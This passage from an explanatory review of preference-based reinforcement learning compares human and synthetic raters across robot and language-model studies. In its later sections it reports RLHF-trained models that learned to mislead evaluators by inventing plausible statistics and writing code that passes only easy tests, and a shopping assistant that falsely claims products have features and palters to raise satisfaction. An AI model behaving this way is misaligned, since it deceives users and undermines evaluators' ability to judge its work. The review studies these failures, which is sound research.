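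Expert play also helped on Q\*bert. Agents that started from it did better after 1,100 synthetic comparisons than agents without it did after 6,800. A rater can only compare what the agent does, so an agent that never reaches interesting situations gets little useful feedback from any rater. Poor results from human comparisons are therefore weak evidence against the human raters unless a synthetic rater does better under the same conditions.

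### Three walking tasks and 2,033 raters

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple ran a much larger comparison. Their agents controlled a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the simulator's own reward, one on synthetic comparisons and one on human comparisons. Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. The reward models learned from 100 comparisons in each of ten rounds, the last at step 190,000, so the policies trained for the final 310,000 steps without new feedback.

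Fifty people judged each pair of clips. Each person chose the better example of the task, called a tie or answered "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. Altogether, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. A majority vote corrects most individual mistakes. If each rater independently had a 70% chance of choosing the better clip, the majority would choose it more than 99% of the time. The majority is much less reliable when raters are almost evenly split.

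The researchers graded each agent by dividing the task reward it earned by what the agent trained on the simulator's reward earned at the same point, then averaging over training:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t(\text{agent trained on comparisons})}{r_t(\text{agent trained on the task reward})}$$

A value of 1 means that comparisons worked as well as the simulator's reward. The results are averages over ten repeats:

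| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round, human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last feedback round, synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last feedback round, human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last feedback round, synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

While feedback continued, agents trained on human feedback and agents trained on synthetic feedback did almost equally well. After it stopped, the agents trained on synthetic feedback did better on every task, with by far the largest gap on standing. The human-trained agents still improved on average, but by less, and on standing they hardly improved at all relative to the agent trained on the task reward.

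At the start of training, human comparisons produced better agents than synthetic ones. All the agents were identical up to the first round, so Metcalf and colleagues could have people and the synthetic rater judge the same clips, most of which showed unstructured movement. They then trained agents for 20,000 steps on each set of labels. The human-trained agents had higher normalised returns than the synthetically trained ones for standing (0.66 vs 0.54), walking (0.87 vs 0.69) and running (1.01 vs 0.96).

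The researchers attribute this to ties. If two walkers are both flailing on the ground and one earns slightly more reward, the synthetic rater labels it the winner, just as it would if that one had walked and the other had fallen. People can call the clips equal, which trains the reward model to treat the difference as unimportant. The synthetic rater never gave a tie in that round, while the crowd often did. Every majority tie therefore counted as a mismatch, which partly explains why their labels matched on only 58% of pairs for running, even though the resulting agents did about equally well.

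### Why the human-trained walkers fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues think that people could no longer guide the agents once all the clips looked fairly good, because the reward model would then have learned too little about good behaviour to improve the agents further. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *DAPPER*, a method for training four-legged robots. People struggle to choose between two clips that are about equally good or bad, even when they can see that the clips differ. DAPPER therefore compares policies trained separately from scratch, which behave more differently than successive versions of one policy, and favours pairs that a rater is likely to be able to choose between. A synthetic rater doesn't need this help, because it can pick a winner however small the difference in score.

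Other evidence from the Apple study fits this explanation badly. If the clips had become harder to tell apart, agreement between raters should have fallen, but it rose. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, increased from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The increase came mainly from raters preferring the same clip, not from rating the same pairs as ties. The researchers suggest that choosing became easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

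Standing is the most puzzling task because it had the largest performance gap, yet by the eighth round raters agreed strongly on most pairs, more than for walking or running. Over training as a whole, human labels also matched the synthetic, score-based labels least on this task. A shared standard that differs from the score could produce this pattern, whereas individual carelessness wouldn't. Raters might have liked a certain posture, understood "standing" differently from how the simulator's reward defines it, or all missed something that the reward counts. Metcalf and colleagues didn't measure how natural the agents looked, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

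The pattern does not fully fit a shared standard either. Agreement between human and synthetic labels fell in the last two rounds for walking, about when the gap opened, but rose slightly for standing and running. The agents trained on different labels also visited different situations after the first round, so their reward models learned from different clips as well as different judgements.

The wording of the task may be a simpler explanation for some of the walking gap. The "walk" that people trained was a run, since both feet left the ground at once. The agent trained to run may have kept a foot on the ground, which would mean the two gaits were swapped. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from the 2017 project, which told raters to favour movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. Neither criterion separates a walk from a run, and a rater who follows the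 first will tend to pick the faster clip.

If raters' mistakes had held the agents back, one might expect training only on the comparisons with most agreement to help. The researchers tried this with the first round of labels. They trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and a random 100:

| Comparisons used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
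| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping the pairs that raters agreed on most gave worse results than choosing pairs at random for standing and walking, and made no clear difference for running. Pairs that everyone finds easy may leave out finer distinctions that an agent also has to learn. But this test used only the first round, when human labels were already doing better than synthetic ones, so it can't show whether the filter would have helped later. Even if it did, filtering by agreement would remove only errors that raters don't share. If most raters liked the same posture, the filter would keep the comparisons that reflected that preference.

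### Choosing the best and worst of six agents

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the reward model with a language model that writes reward functions as code, as *Eureka* does. In each round, the language model writes six functions and a program trains an agent on each. A volunteer watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. The language model then uses these choices and training statistics to write six new functions. After five rounds, the volunteer chooses a final agent from the earlier favourites. In the synthetic version, a program picks the best and worst agents by task score.

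Five volunteers who were new to the tasks took part in this comparison. The quadcopter had to hover near a fixed point, the ant and the humanoid had to run as fast as possible, and two robot hands had to turn an object to a target orientation. The researchers also tested the language model without any feedback. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Choices made by | Quadcopter | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro Hand |
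|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no feedback) | −0.041 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| Volunteers | −0.018 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 | 24.13 |
| Task score | −0.020 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |

The agents that volunteers guided did about equally well on the quadcopter task and scored 4% to 19% lower on the others. For the humanoid and the Allegro Hand, the volunteers' choices brought almost no improvement over no feedback.

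Some of the gap comes from how the researchers ran the experiment. The synthetic version used GPT-4, while the human version used GPT-4o. The researchers also scored the two versions differently. They took the highest score that any agent reached in any round of the synthetic version, but in the human version they took the score of an agent the volunteer had chosen. A volunteer who guided training just as well could therefore get a lower result by overlooking a faster agent.

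One volunteer made a mistake when comparing humanoid agents in the first round. The six agents had task scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly ruled out the two slowest, which were mostly spinning, and recognised that two others were slower than the rest. But the volunteer then judged the remaining two, which were moving in slightly different directions, by how quickly they ran out of view, and picked the agent that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. The mistake didn't ruin training, and the volunteer's favourite in the last round scored 6.98.

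This volunteer wanted the faster agent and misjudged which one it was. Appearance could still have affected such judgements, because Yu and colleagues say that volunteers estimated running speed partly from posture. A smooth runner might then look faster than it is. That would be an error about speed caused by a preference for certain movements, so it would be hard to attribute to either explanation alone.

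The researchers left out a task in which a robotic dog had to follow randomly chosen movement commands. A volunteer watching the video couldn't tell whether the robot had followed them, so leaving the task out was sensible. But agents trained on human judgements would probably have done much worse on it than agents trained on the score. The modest gaps in the table come from tasks in which people can at least roughly see whether the agent succeeded.

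### Passing over a successful jump

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the humanoid "jump like a real human", a task for which they had no satisfactory score. The language model's reward functions often produced an odd jump in which the robot raised one leg, pushed off with the other and then lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer. A score that measured only height would have counted this as a success.

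In the first round, one volunteer passed over this jump and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. The task was to jump like a person, and the volunteer evidently thought the two-legged attempt was a better start, although the choice on its own looks like a preference for appearance over success. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs, lowering its upper body and jumping. In this case, the volunteer's choice served the stated goal better than a measurement of height would have.

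The same choice could do more harm in ordinary training from comparisons. A reward model would learn only that the failed attempt was worth more than the successful jump, and a policy could maximise that reward by crouching forever. The language model also had the description of the task, and its reward code included a term for upward movement, so it could treat the volunteer's choice as a hint about style while still rewarding the agent for leaving the ground.

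Seventeen of twenty other people preferred the resulting agent to one produced without feedback. That is similar to the fifteen out of twenty who preferred *Eureka*'s slower runner. But this vote doesn't compare human choices with choices by score, and it included no measurement of how high either agent jumped. It is also unclear whether a person or a language model chose the agent produced without feedback. In the original account, a volunteer picked it from agents trained without feedback. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same vote but says that GPT-4o picked it. If GPT-4o made the choice, it may have passed over a jump that people would have liked better.

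### Looping a drone

In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops, a task in which style is a large part of the goal. They also wrote a reward by hand that increased with the drone's speed around a circle and decreased if the drone drifted out of the circle's plane or received jerky commands.

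The rater, who had also written the reward, made 1,000 usable comparisons of 1.25-second clips in less than five hours. In the 924 comparisons that were not ties, the rater chose the clip with the higher hand-written reward 561 times (60.7%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reward. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to express in a formula that scores one moment at a time. Inexperience can't explain the disagreement, because the rater knew exactly what the task was meant to be.

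Occasional slips probably can't account for such low agreement. In the study of robot-arm videos by Lyu and colleagues, people who saw plain videos repeated their earlier choice 79% of the time. If each answer reflects a rater's real preference with probability $q$, two answers to the same question will match with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Setting this equal to 0.79 gives $q \approx 0.88$. A rater that consistent, whose preferences matched the formula exactly, would agree with it about 88% of the time. The drone clips may have been harder to judge, though, especially because the program chose many pairs on which its reward models disagreed. Having the rater judge some pairs twice would have shown how much of the rater's disagreement with the formula was noise.

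Some of the disagreement could come from information the raters lacked, so it doesn't have to mean that the formula was wrong either. The researchers point out that a rater can see the shape of a flight path but not how fast the drone is rotating or how much energy it uses, and that the rater's impression depends on the camera angle. The formula also penalised jerky commands, which a rater would notice only if they visibly affected the flight.

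The researchers flew four policies on a real drone weighing 220 grams: one trained on the hand-written reward, one on synthetic comparisons with a standard method, one on synthetic comparisons with their own method, and one on human comparisons with their own method. All four flew continuous loops. In simulation, the first three averaged scores of 432, 239 and 382, with large differences between repeats. The standard method averaged only 55% of the score from the hand-written reward, but its policy could still fly the loop, perhaps because the researchers flew its best version.

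The researchers gave no score for the human-trained policy, and the rater chose which version of it to fly. They also didn't ask anyone to compare the four flights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the human-trained drone flew more beautifully, or whether it gave up any speed or precision to do so. It does show that human comparisons can teach an agent the manoeuvre even when they often contradict the hand-written reward. The same method also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, without a hand-written reward.

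### What the gap measures

The gap between human-trained and synthetically trained agents reflects how far raters' judgements differ from the task score and how much those differences affect learning, not how much people overvalue appearance. Perceptual error is the best-documented cause, particularly for the volunteer who misjudged the humanoid's speed. A flawed score is the more convincing explanation for the jump, and probably for much of the disagreement about the drone. For the standing walker, raters may share a liking for a certain look, but the other explanations are also possible.

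If human feedback rewards appearance over competence, the human-trained agent should look better than the one trained on synthetic feedback but do the task less well, and people aware of both differences would still prefer it. None of these experiments tested for this combination. Metcalf and colleagues could have, since they trained agents on both kinds of feedback for the same three tasks. They could have asked new raters which walker stood more successfully and, separately, which looked more natural.

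The size of the gaps limits how strongly raters could have favoured appearance on these tasks. If raters choose good-looking failures even slightly more often than not, intensive training on their judgements can produce an agent that nearly always fails. None of the walkers came close to that. After the last feedback round, the human-trained agents had about 64% of the synthetically trained agents' normalised return for standing, and 88% for walking and running. Raters who cared mainly about appearance would probably have produced worse agents, unless looking good and doing well went together, as they often do in walking. The instructions also named the goal, and the clips usually showed whether the agent was making progress towards it. A small gap under these conditions is weak evidence about tasks where a failure can look like a success.

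Later work often simulates human raters instead of recruiting them, so how they are simulated matters. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests its method on four simulated walking and running robots with scripted users, who weight features of the movement differently. To make the users more realistic, the researchers randomly changed 16% or 28% of the users' answers.

Random changes to users' answers are a much milder problem than a shared preference for appearance. If every user prefers a successful clip to a failed one, changing 28% of the answers still leaves the successful clip with 72% of the votes. A shared preference for appearance can give the failed clip the majority. A method can therefore cope well with random errors and still train an agent to look good at the expense of the task.

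## Polished text and code that fail the task

Most training on human preferences is now done on language models. Text and code are useful for this question because many answers are clearly right or wrong, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong one. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce preference data for the most popular models, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the feedback comes from people rather than AI judges. The best evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers can train or inspect themselves.

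### Errors behind a confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, report an early experiment that varied how confident an answer sounded. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure of the topic. Crowdworkers marked each response for factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

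| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors in hesitant responses three times as often as in confident ones, but the researchers found that hesitant responses actually contained errors half as often. Hosking and colleagues suggest that hesitant responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind, so their rates are rough, but the gap between 2% and 25% is too large to be due to chance.

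The crowdworkers were answering a direct question about facts, so they missed the errors rather than forgiving them. In another experiment, one group gave 900 responses a single overall rating from one to five, and a different group marked the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Because these raters gave only an overall rating, they may have missed the errors or cared little about them.

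Asking separate questions did not make the answers fully independent either. Some responses in the experiment were replies to a different prompt, and crowdworkers marked these as factually wrong more often, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression had apparently affected their answers about facts, which could also have happened with the BASALT forms.

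### From longer answers to biased reward models

In the same year, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from preference training was just added length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of comparisons and sorted its responses into groups of similar length, each spanning 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then compared rewards before and after training within each group. If $w_b$ is the share of all responses in group $b$, the part of the gain that length does not explain is

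$$\frac{\sum_b w_b \left( R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}} \right)}{R^{\text{after}} - R^{\text{before}}}$$

For general questions with human comparisons, only 2% of the reward gain was not explained by longer responses. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and responses of the same length earned almost the same reward as before training. The 2% figure is fragile, though, because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. For technical questions, where the comparisons came from upvotes on a question-and-answer site, it was 53%.

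Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. On the general questions, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the model trained on the learned reward did so in 58%. This doesn't show that people simply like long answers, because the raters were language models, which may have their own bias toward length. The formula also added only 18 tokens on average, while picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model added 41 and won 48% of comparisons. Training on length must have changed something else about the responses, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

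Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and developers have since tried to remove the preference for length. In some cases they have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a wordy correct one (477). A reward model whose scores were based only on correctness would score the two correct answers above the wrong one equally often. An older model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did so more often when it was concise, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

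Reward models' preference for confident answers has proved more persistent. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left the rest unchanged. All five reward models tended to prefer a wrong answer without this hedge to the same answer with it. Hedging a correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy in choosing it by 22.6% on average. Preferring the unhedged answer seems reasonable when it is right, but a user is better off with a warning when it is wrong.

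These tests used reward models, which can have stronger preferences than the people who supplied the comparisons. To compare the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed as similar as possible. For example, a rewrite could turn a sentence into a numbered list or add technical jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

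The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. That slight preference may not have been for the jargon itself, since those responses could have been better in other ways. In the controlled pairs, the reward models still favoured jargon much more often than people did, possibly because they had learned to treat it as an easy cue for quality.

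Correcting one feature at a time may therefore not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several related features, correcting for one can push training towards the others. For instance, a model that is no longer rewarded for length might start to sound more certain.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Unlike these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to human judgement after a model has trained on a learned reward. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on two tasks with known answers, and asked people to judge the results before and after training.

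In the question-answering task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the researchers had removed applicants who blindly agreed with the model.

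In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for benchmark problems that had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators on both tasks earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

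The rewards used in training only approximated these people's judgements. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried one reward model trained on earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general votes between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

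| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
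| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last two rows are the most informative because they include only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. People accepted many more of these incorrect outputs after training. In the middle column, evaluators did worse than random guessing.

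Evaluators put in as much effort after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

Training had changed the outputs in ways that suited these evaluators. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsense. Afterward, the model produced plausible quotations and statistics, and it was less likely to argue for one answer and then switch to the other. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with figures for the economic benefits of open access. The evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right.

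The programs fooled students by passing a few easy tests, not by looking well written. Training made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students relied more on running tests. Programs from before training usually failed the first test a student wrote. Some programs from after training passed all of a student's tests but still failed most of the benchmark's. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the later one passed 26.8%, but the student recognized only the earlier one as wrong.

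As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the problems again. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning always makes mistakes more convincing, whatever it rewards.

### A replication with the whole story

However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that it cut each passage to at most 482 tokens before giving it to the model. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that in 86 to 88% of the examples, the passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

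A model trained this way can learn to write a persuasive argument even though it can rarely find the right answer and the reward model can't detect when it has. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, about 98% of the model's answers in each run were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The human evaluators in the original study could at least look at the full passage.

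Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training on the general reward, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. So the same kind of preference reward can improve competence when the information needed to judge an answer is available.

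They attribute the original effect in simulation entirely to the missing information, which is slightly more than their results support. When they removed most of the story again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing information evidently prevented the model from becoming more accurate, but the older model or the different prompts must also have contributed to the original decline.

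They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. Even if they had, users could be better off overall because they would see fewer wrong answers. Suppose people accept 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% after it, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%.

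Chandna and colleagues examined the programming task less thoroughly. The program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code, which could also explain why the programs became harder to read. Wen and colleagues told the replicators that they had deliberately limited the information, because real raters can't check long documents either. That is true of some rating jobs, but a developer would normally give the model itself the document it has to answer questions about, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to ordinary preference training.

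The human results still show that a model trained to get approval from a judge that had too little information can mislead people. The evaluators could read the passage and were paid for accuracy, but three minutes was not long enough to check everything.

### Satisfaction without the facts

A shopping assistant is a simpler case because the customer starts out knowing less than the assistant. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated shops with three products to choose from. The user could see only the prices, while the assistant had a full or partial list of features. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for whether it is true.

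To measure this indifference, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each shop and varied what the assistant knew about a feature the user had asked for. The product might have the feature or lack it, or the assistant might have no information. They created 3,600 scenarios and compared a Llama-3-8b model before and after it had trained to maximise immediate user satisfaction. A language model classified what the assistant claimed:

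| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | Claimed the product had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating after training, an increase of 48%. The paper attributes these ratings to an "evaluator", which could be a person or a program, so it is safer to treat the figure as a measure of the training goal than of shoppers' satisfaction. The researchers set the product's features themselves, so they could identify the false claims without relying on the ratings.

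Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products' features and used the probabilities it gave each answer to estimate what it represented as true. Training had not made the model much more confused about the products, but its claims now followed these estimates much less closely. That fits a policy that earns reward for good news regardless of the facts, although the multiple-choice test only indirectly measures what a model represents as true.

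The researchers also used a language model to count four kinds of misleading language. Claims without evidence became 55.6% more frequent, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) 57.8%. Vague qualifiers and empty, flowery language also increased. People find these categories hard to apply, and human judges agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. The language model matched the majority of judges in 70 to 90% of cases, so the broad rise is more reliable than the exact figures.

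Liang and colleagues estimated how each kind of language affected the value of what users chose. Flowery language, the most obviously cosmetic kind, mattered least, with no clear effect before or after training. Paltering, which misleads with statements that a careful reader could confirm as true, reduced the value both before and after training. Its estimated harm nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale.

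The size of the effect depends heavily on the situation. On a broader set of 2,400 requests to AI assistants, the same kind of training increased each type of misleading language by only 8 to 10%. The shop was close to a worst case because the user couldn't see the features and gave the rating before being able to find out about them.

### Votes adjusted for style

Public chatbot rankings have a similar problem, and they have no list of correct answers to check the votes against. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, read responses from two models and vote for one or call a tie. These votes determine the rankings and also provide training data for reward models, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

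One can adjust such a ranking for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and each $x$ is a difference in style between their responses, such as how much longer A's response is or how many more headings and lists it has. The weights $b$ are the same for every pair of models. A fitting procedure estimates the strengths and weights together from all the votes, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

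Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If A's responses are usually longer, and votes across the whole site suggest that the extra length adds 0.25, A's remaining lead is 0.16. The adjusted ranking then predicts that A would win about 54% of votes against B if their responses were equally long. If the extra length added more than 0.41, B would rank above A.

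The adjustment can work because a model's responses vary in length, and users sometimes prefer the shorter of two responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on such votes. It selects pairs in which the user preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that favours only length and formatting would get all of these pairs wrong.

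However, the statistical adjustment doesn't distinguish longer responses that won because they looked thorough from those that won because they included something the user needed. If better answers tend to be longer, the adjustment attributes some of their quality to length and removes it from the ranking. It also doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic. The adjusted ranking estimates which model users would prefer if the measured features were equal, and users may still prefer the model whose answer is wrong.

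### When presentation is part of the work

There is good reason to keep some preferences for style. Someone who asks for instructions may need numbered steps, and a full explanation takes more words than a bare answer. Ratings that reward these features may reflect what the user wants better than a test that checks only the final answer.

Human judgements partly support this objection. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people shared most of the reward models' preference for lists. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response. A correction can also make the reward worse, as in the newer reward models that scored long correct answers below short wrong ones.

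AI judges may still value formatting more than readers do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with two people on 30 pairs of responses. The people chose the response with more formatting 57% of the time, and four of the AI judges chose it more often than that. But with only 60 human judgements, 57% is also consistent with no preference. A third volunteer chose "Response 1" for every pair, so those ratings contain no information about quality or style.

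To answer the objection, an experiment has to change an answer's presentation without changing whether the answer is right. Fein and colleagues came close with the hedging phrase, which left the answer itself the same. Wen and colleagues did something similar by comparing outputs on problems that the model got wrong both times. In the shopping study, the claims about the product changed while the facts about it stayed the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues meant their rewritten responses to keep the content constant, but making a specific answer vague removes information that a reader might need.

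The early work on length did not hold correctness fixed, so it can't show how much of the added text was useful. Hosking and colleagues didn't hold it fixed either, since confident responses contained more errors, but they addressed the objection another way, by comparing what crowdworkers noticed with a more careful check. Crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was confident. In the study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after the model was trained. Clearer writing should make errors easier to find, so whatever had improved about those responses was not their clarity.

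The same test has not yet produced a comparable result for lists and headings. Researchers could show people correct and incorrect answers, each in a plain and a formatted version, and ask whether each answer is right. If formatting helps people understand, they should accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones. If they accept more of both, formatting is making answers look better whether or not they are correct.

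## Changing what raters are told, asked and shown

Developers who want people to keep judging the agent can still change the instructions raters get, the questions they answer and the information they see. Researchers have mostly measured how such changes affect other errors, such as overlooked facts or mistaken beliefs about the agent, and seldom how they affect raters' preference for appearance over competence.

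### An instruction for the two clips

The cheapest change is to tell raters what to do when success and appearance conflict. For the robot that lurches to the flag and the one that strides past it, the instruction could be:

> The robot's task is to reach the flag. If only one robot reaches it, choose that robot, however awkwardly it moves. If neither does, choose the one that gets closer. If they do equally well, choose the one that moves more smoothly. If you can't see how a robot did, answer "can't tell".

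Under this rule, the lurching robot wins, and smoothness only breaks ties. The contractors judging the four-legged Ant had a similar ranked rule, with upright posture first and speed second.

The sentence about failures matters most early in training, when the agent rarely reaches the flag. Without it, raters would judge nearly every early pair by smoothness, and the agent could learn to stride smoothly before it ever got close to the flag.

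Even if raters follow the instruction, the reward model can learn to reward smoothness instead of success. Raters will choose the smoother robot when both reach the flag, and they will choose a smooth robot that reaches it over an awkward one that doesn't. Smoothness predicts all of these choices, so a reward model trained only on such pairs can fit them without learning to reward success. To prevent this, the developer has to include pairs in which an awkward robot succeeds and a smooth one fails, even though the right choice seems obvious.

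The instruction also leaves a lot undecided. It doesn't define what counts as reaching the flag, so raters may disagree about a robot that falls across it. It always ranks a successful robot above an unsuccessful one, though an engineer might reject a robot that wrecks its knee on the way. If the clip ends while both robots are still walking, raters must prefer the one closer to the flag, even if it is about to fall. A rater could reasonably judge such a clip by what it shows or by what would probably happen next.

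### Judging the clip or the decision

The standard fitting procedure assumes that raters go by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. They may instead go by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R_{\text{clip}} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

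Here $R_{\text{clip}}$ is the partial return, and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still earn from situation $s$.

The two can disagree in a simple delivery game. A van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for landing on a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Two clips, each three moves long, start six moves from the destination. In one, the van drives towards the destination, and in the other it drives away and ends on a coin.

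| | Towards the destination | Away, to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Most it could still earn | 47 | 41 |
| Total | 44 | 39 |
| Regret (the best possible total is 44) | 0 | 5 |

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters will choose the coin 73% of the time if they judge by partial return, but will choose the drive towards the destination more than 99% of the time if they judge by regret.

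In an example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Partial return is higher for the first car, because the scrape is the only damage in either clip. A rater who judges by partial return will therefore tend to reward any failure that shows no damage before the clip ends.

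People seem to choose more by regret than by partial return. The same paper reports 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game like this one. Regret predicted their choices with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The advantage is fairly small, but fitting a reward by partial return has another weakness in tasks that end on success. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches its goal. Under partial return, a learned reward of +1 per step predicts the same choices between clips of equal length, but an agent trained on it will avoid the goal to keep collecting reward.

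### Teaching raters a rule

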